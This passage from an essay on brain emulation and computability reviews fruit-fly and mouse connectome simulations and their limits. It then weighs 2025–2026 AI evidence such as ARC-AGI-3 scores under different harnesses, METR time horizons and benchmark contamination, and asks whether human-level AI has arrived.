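In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, covering 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that software traced the neurons through the images, and people then spent 33 years of working time correcting its mistakes.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned about 127,000 of these neurons into a very simple simulation. Each neuron has a voltage v that changes according to

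dv/dt = (g − (v − V<sub>rest</sub>))/T

Here V<sub>rest</sub> is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. Each synapse from the firing neuron then raises g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts if the connection is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. All neurons follow the same rule with the same constants. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275-millivolt value and took everything else from the wiring or from earlier work.

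The researchers first activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar. In a real fly, this makes a motor neuron called MN9 fire, which lifts part of the fly's feeding tube. MN9 also fired in every run of the simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the actual wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the feeding tube lifted. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would lift it. Ten of those did, and so did four others that the simulation had missed. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent, but predicting that no type would lift the tube would have scored 87 per cent. Finding 10 of the 14 types that worked is more impressive. Of all 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding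 this experiment.

Some of the correct predictions weren't obvious from the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and an experiment confirmed this.

Some of the simulation's mistakes may come from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect, whereas many real neurons are always somewhat active. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the simulation was wrong about a neuron they call Phantom. It was also wrong about one called Usnea, possibly because it omits neuropeptides. When the researchers disrupted neuropeptide production in Usnea, flies behaved as if the neuron were silent.

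Wiring seems to predict much more in the fly than in the worm, but the two tests were very different. Most of the fly predictions were about whether a neuron would respond at all, in circuits for feeding and grooming that biologists already knew well. Randi and colleagues tested the size of the response across most of the worm's head. Neuropeptides may also matter more in the worm, because they don't have far to drift.

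### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, showed a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding. One of the company's founders called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* points out that the brain model came from the 2024 paper and that Eon hadn't released the new part, the link between brain and body.

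The 2024 scan covered the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that Eon therefore connected signals from the brain to movement patterns in the body model. Without details of that connection, outsiders can't tell how much of the walking comes from the copied brain and how much from the body model. The simulated fly also can't form long-term memories, because its synapses never change.

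*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) showed how misleading such a video could be. The neuroscientist John Tuthill and three colleagues connected the wiring of a worm to a simulated fly's body and trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Worms have no legs, but the fly walked very realistically because the network between the brain and the body had learned to produce the walking. This doesn't prove that Eon's fly works the same way, but it does mean realistic movement is poor evidence of a faithful copy.

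Mineault found the same problem in a series of popular demonstrations later in 2026, including a fly brain that played the video game *Beat Saber*. Its creator said that it could play only the one song it had learned, and it hardly used what it saw. Mineault thinks nobody has uploaded a fly.

A better attempt may soon be possible. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps the nerve cord as well as the brain. So does a female connectome from June 2026, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*. With these maps, engineers could now use a fly's real motor neurons instead of ready-made movements.

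### The mouse

In 2025, the MICrONS project published a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which is the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in such detail. The diagram contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but a mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the diagram covers only about 0.2 per cent of the brain. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons in it. Before scanning the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it watched videos. Very few other datasets combine the wiring and activity of one animal. The team found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, which suggests that wiring could help predict activity in mammals too.

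Simulations of the mouse brain are much larger than its wiring diagrams. In 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This showed that a computer could handle a model of that size, but the simulation didn't copy any individual mouse's brain. The researchers based its connections on data from many mice, since nobody had scanned an entire cortex in enough detail, and they left out the changes in synapses that allow an animal to learn.

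### What a wiring diagram leaves out

We can write a wiring diagram as a table of numbers A<sub>ij</sub>, each giving the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Mineault notes that the table omits how much current each synapse passes on, how long the signal takes, and each neuron's electrical properties. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing diagrams, also show very little of the chemistry. Even the worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that ordinary light can reveal fine details, and it can label particular proteins at the same time.

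A scan also captures only a single moment, while synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear as an animal learns. A copy with fixed synapses might remember the original's life but wouldn't remember a conversation it had that morning. To keep learning, it would need the rules for how each kind of synapse changes, which engineers would have to get from living tissue.

Single neurons are complicated as well. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could do it. If human neurons are this complicated, the simple rule that Shiu and colleagues used won't be enough, and a brain may do more computing than the estimates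 in the last section suggest. But the result doesn't support the idea that neurons do something uncomputable, because the model of the cell is itself a program.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this detail matters. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them in a study published in 2025. About 70 per cent agreed that connections and the strengths of synapses are mainly what preserve long-term memories, but respondents disagreed about which finer features were essential. The median respondent thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to create an emulation. The median forecasts for emulation were around 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The dates deserve little weight because experts have predicted progress in AI so badly, but judging by the 40 per cent estimate, many specialists take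 the idea seriously.

### Costs and bottlenecks

Mapping has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm diagram cost about $16,500 in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain about $10 trillion, and mammals' neurons are bigger and harder to trace. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would total about a billion gigabytes for a mouse and at least two trillion for a human, although new methods can compress them up to 128-fold.

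Running the copy may be easier than making it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which one advanced chip can perform. They estimate that it would also need one or two terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven such chips. Moving data between the chips fast enough is harder.

The hardest problem is recording living brains, because researchers have to capture the activity as it happens, whereas they can take years to scan a dead brain. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's neurons and 1 per cent of a mouse's, and most are too slow to show individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure determines activity in small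 animals, then use that knowledge to fill in the missing information for large ones.

By one estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, which seems very unlikely because current projects aim to map only 2 or 3 per cent of a mouse's brain.

### Missing data or something uncomputable?

The failures of brain emulations so far seem to come mainly from missing data. No one has tried to run an emulation with everything biologists already know matters, such as synapse strengths and the effects of neuropeptides. When researchers have investigated wrong predictions, they have often found ordinary chemical or electrical explanations, and better measurements have improved the predictions.

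But this doesn't show that brains are computable. The large errors in today's models could easily hide a small uncomputable effect. Sandberg and Bostrom list computability as an assumption of their roadmap and suggest that trying to emulate a brain could reveal whether it is false.

The worm is the best place to test whether missing data explains the earlier failures. Researchers could measure the wiring, synapse strengths and chemistry of individual worms, build a model of each, and predict how each worm would respond to stimulation they hadn't used to build its model. They would also repeat each stimulation many times to measure how much a real worm's responses vary. If the models' errors shrank to the size of this variation as researchers added each kind of data, missing data would explain the failures. The test would have to compare each model's internal activity with the worm's, because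 *The digital sphinx* shows that matching its movements isn't enough.

If the errors stopped shrinking while they were still much larger than the natural variation, the model would be missing something, but that could still be an unknown chemical or details too fine for the chosen level. To attribute the errors to uncomputable physics, researchers would have to isolate a small enough part, such as a single neuron, control everything that affects it, and find that it consistently departed from what known physics predicts. They would also need the kind of evidence Deutsch described, a well-tested theory whose predictions no program could calculate.

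A successful worm emulation wouldn't prove that a human brain is computable, since someone could argue that human brains use a process that worms lack. That argument would be harder for Penrose and Hameroff to make than for most people, because worm neurons also contain microtubules. They would have to explain why microtubules do something uncomputable in people but make no detectable difference in worms.

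## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

If a program does a task, anyone who said that no program could do it was wrong. A failure shows much less, because a different program might succeed. Recent AI systems have had striking successes and some embarrassing failures, and what we can learn from either depends on how the system was tested.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a collection of small puzzle games that tests how quickly a player can work out something unfamiliar. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

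The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level it set a baseline *h*, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A program that completes the level gets (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> of the credit, where *a* is the number of actions it took, up to a cap slightly above full marks. A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more.

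When the games came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. The newest scores below come from ARC Prize's results page and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

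| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Best score on any harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation changed its baseline and reissued fifteen games in April, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable, as *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out. But even doubling every baseline would only about quadruple a score, far too little to explain the rise since March.

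The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people in ten finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones in the table.

### Why one model has two scores

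On the standard harness, a model starts each move with only the record of play and any notes it wrote, without the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra did far better with this harness and cost less to run. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent.

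OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its researchers found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was working out the game again at every move and lost access to its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing two memory settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a bigger difference.

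ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to win with it. I think the higher score is more relevant to what software can do, since memory is part of the software. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only their notes would presumably do worse too. But the higher score should be compared only with scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness.

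Using a harness would be cheating if its programmers had written their own understanding of the games into it. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses after they had seen three of the games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another, so the researchers' strategies helped with one game but not the other. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which only manages memory.

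ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra instead beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and took about half as many actions on average. But its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses.

### How long a task can AI finish?

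METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, describes a model's ability by its "time horizon". METR estimates how long human experts take to do various software tasks and then gives the same tasks to the model. The longer a task takes a person, the less likely the model is to complete it. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is one half. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert five hours, however long the model itself takes.

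In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, warns readers not to take the second figure literally. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and its staff often had to guess how long a person would need for them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

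Other researchers have checked METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but that errors in the human times could make any one horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. It is also unclear what a doubling means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and concluded that raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

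Longer horizons count against the common argument that small errors must accumulate until a language model fails at any long task. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. It would then have an even chance of finishing a 69-minute task. To have the same chance on a twelve-hour task, it would have to get the risk below 0.1 per cent per minute, by making fewer mistakes or correcting more of them. Models seem to have done something like this on METR's tasks, and nobody has shown that the risk can't fall further.

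These tasks may not be typical of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that researchers favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can score them. Using data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI, he finds that it handles much shorter tasks in practice than METR's results suggest. He also finds that, in OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. Both sets of figures could be right, because a test has a definite goal, whereas an employee often has to find out what the goal is and may learn only later that a colleague wanted something else.

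### Analogies and unpublished research

Children did better than AI in a 2025 study by Claire Stevenson and three colleagues. The researchers gave children aged seven to nine, adults and four language models letter puzzles such as "If 'ab' changes to 'ac', what should 'gh' change to?" They then gave them similar puzzles in the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of symbols. The University of Amsterdam gives headline scores of 67 per cent for the children and 34 per cent for the models. The models had particular trouble with the symbols, sometimes getting less than 20 per cent right.

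Stevenson concluded that even young children understand an alphabet as an ordered sequence, while the models mainly recognise patterns from situations they already know. That is a reasonable account of the models she tested, but they all predate the systems that have done well on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires players to find rules among unfamiliar symbols. Running the same puzzles on current models would show whether they still have this weakness.

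More recently, AI agents failed at tasks closer to a researcher's job. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported on agents that tackled research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. The study was very small, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result fits Naam's argument. A computer can check whether code runs or a formal proof is valid, but scoring whether an experiment was worth doing or supports its conclusion is much harder.

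### Are the benchmarks sound?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores are poor evidence of intelligence because the tests are flawed or the models have already seen the answers. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix real problems in publicly available software. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the solutions were in the training data.

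These two faults have opposite effects. A model that has memorised a solution scores higher than it should, but some of the flawed tests rejected working code, which lowers scores. The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit, not to the whole benchmark.

Landgrebe and Smith cite other evidence of inflated scores. When SWE-bench Pro, which includes software that isn't public, was released, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored more than 70 per cent on the older test. They accept that some of the difference arose because the new tasks were longer and harder. In another study, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies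 privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

This is a strong argument against taking published scores at face value. But Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on anything absent from their training data, and they expect hidden, constantly renewed tests to confirm this. Their essay is from October 2026, a month after Astra's results, yet most of the benchmarks they examine are older and of a different kind.

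Hiding a test's answers doesn't always keep the test out of training. ARC Prize thinks its first two tests, which use grid puzzles, leaked in indirectly. A company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, so that hidden puzzles of the same type are no longer really new. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code those puzzles use, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

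ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. The foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games hidden and designed them to differ from the public ones. It also has a rough measure of novelty. The designers consider two games too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. A fair test of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction needs an independent measure of this kind.

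Even so, the measure compares the games only with one another, not with a company's training data. Companies could have made similar games and trained models on them in the just over five months between the release and Astra's score, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. But such practice wouldn't explain why the same model did so much better when it kept its memory. And if a model did learn from practice games how to explore unfamiliar ones, it learned a general skill, as people do when they get better at puzzles through practice.

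Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these games all have fixed rules and a definite end, while life has neither. ARC Prize agrees that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Success at them therefore doesn't refute the view that human-level AI is impossible. It is still evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about hidden tests, and to defend that prediction they would have to specify an open-ended test before anyone knows how AI will do on it.

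### Would stricter tests expose a difference?

Van Rooij and colleagues, who call current AI systems decoys, similarly predict that rigorous tests would quickly show how unlike people these systems are. They write that anyone who finds their AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Stevenson's study fits this prediction, since the models seemed competent until the alphabet changed.

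They may well be right that these systems are not human-like. Astra kept track of ARC-AGI-3 games in a dense algebraic shorthand it invented as it played, and few people would play a puzzle game that way. But a system can match an ability without resembling the people who have it, as chess programs did after Dreyfus said that none could play a decent game. If the question is whether software can do what people do, a difference in style matters only if it causes a failure.

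The prediction's wording also makes it hard to refute, because any test that an AI system passes can count as not critical enough. A difference between AI and people would not confirm the Ingenia theorem either, because a system could be very unlike a person and still do slightly better than chance at acting as a person might.

### Has human-level AI arrived?

A comment published in *Nature* in 2026 argued that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" when Astra came out, though his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that such systems run on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that Astra was AGI. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School calls today's systems "jagged", meaning superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

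ARC Prize does not claim that OpenAI's Astra model is AGI. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But when the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

Much of this disagreement is about what "human-level" means. No individual can do everything that people can do, and we still consider people intelligent if they can't write software or speak Chinese. If human-level AI only has to converse sensibly and solve a wide range of written problems about as well as an educated person, current systems have a good claim to it. One AI developer quoted by Entrepreneur sets a much higher standard, that we must be able to trust the output without checking it. Very few people would meet that standard, and even professional journalists have editors check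 their work.

The foundation's definition seems better than either of these. Under it, a system is AGI if it can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A new employee may know less than a language model, but usually learns within a few months what their colleagues want, which mistakes matter and when to ask for help. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that AI can now learn the rules of a small, closed world very efficiently. Naam's data and the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that it does less well when the task is messy and nobody supplies a score. By this definition, human-level AI probably hasn't arrived, although there is still little evidence from real work.

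### What a score can't settle

None of these results is direct evidence about consciousness. ARC-AGI-3 is scored by counting actions, and Searle could imagine himself working through Astra's program by hand and getting the same score without understanding anything about the game. Failure isn't evidence against consciousness either, since many of the foundation's human testers didn't finish the games they tried, and nobody doubts that they were conscious. A high score undermines only the argument that machines can't be conscious because they could never learn an unfamiliar game.

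A failure by today's systems also doesn't show an obstacle in principle. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation studied 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models scored below 1 per cent, which the foundation traced to three recurring kinds of error. That analysis may have been right about those two models, but within months newer ones were winning most of the benchmark's games. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a model's failures can also come partly from its settings.

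Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. The first systems to try it may score close to zero, as the first systems to try ARC-AGI-3 did. Such scores would show that those systems lack the ability, but they wouldn't show that every program must lack it.
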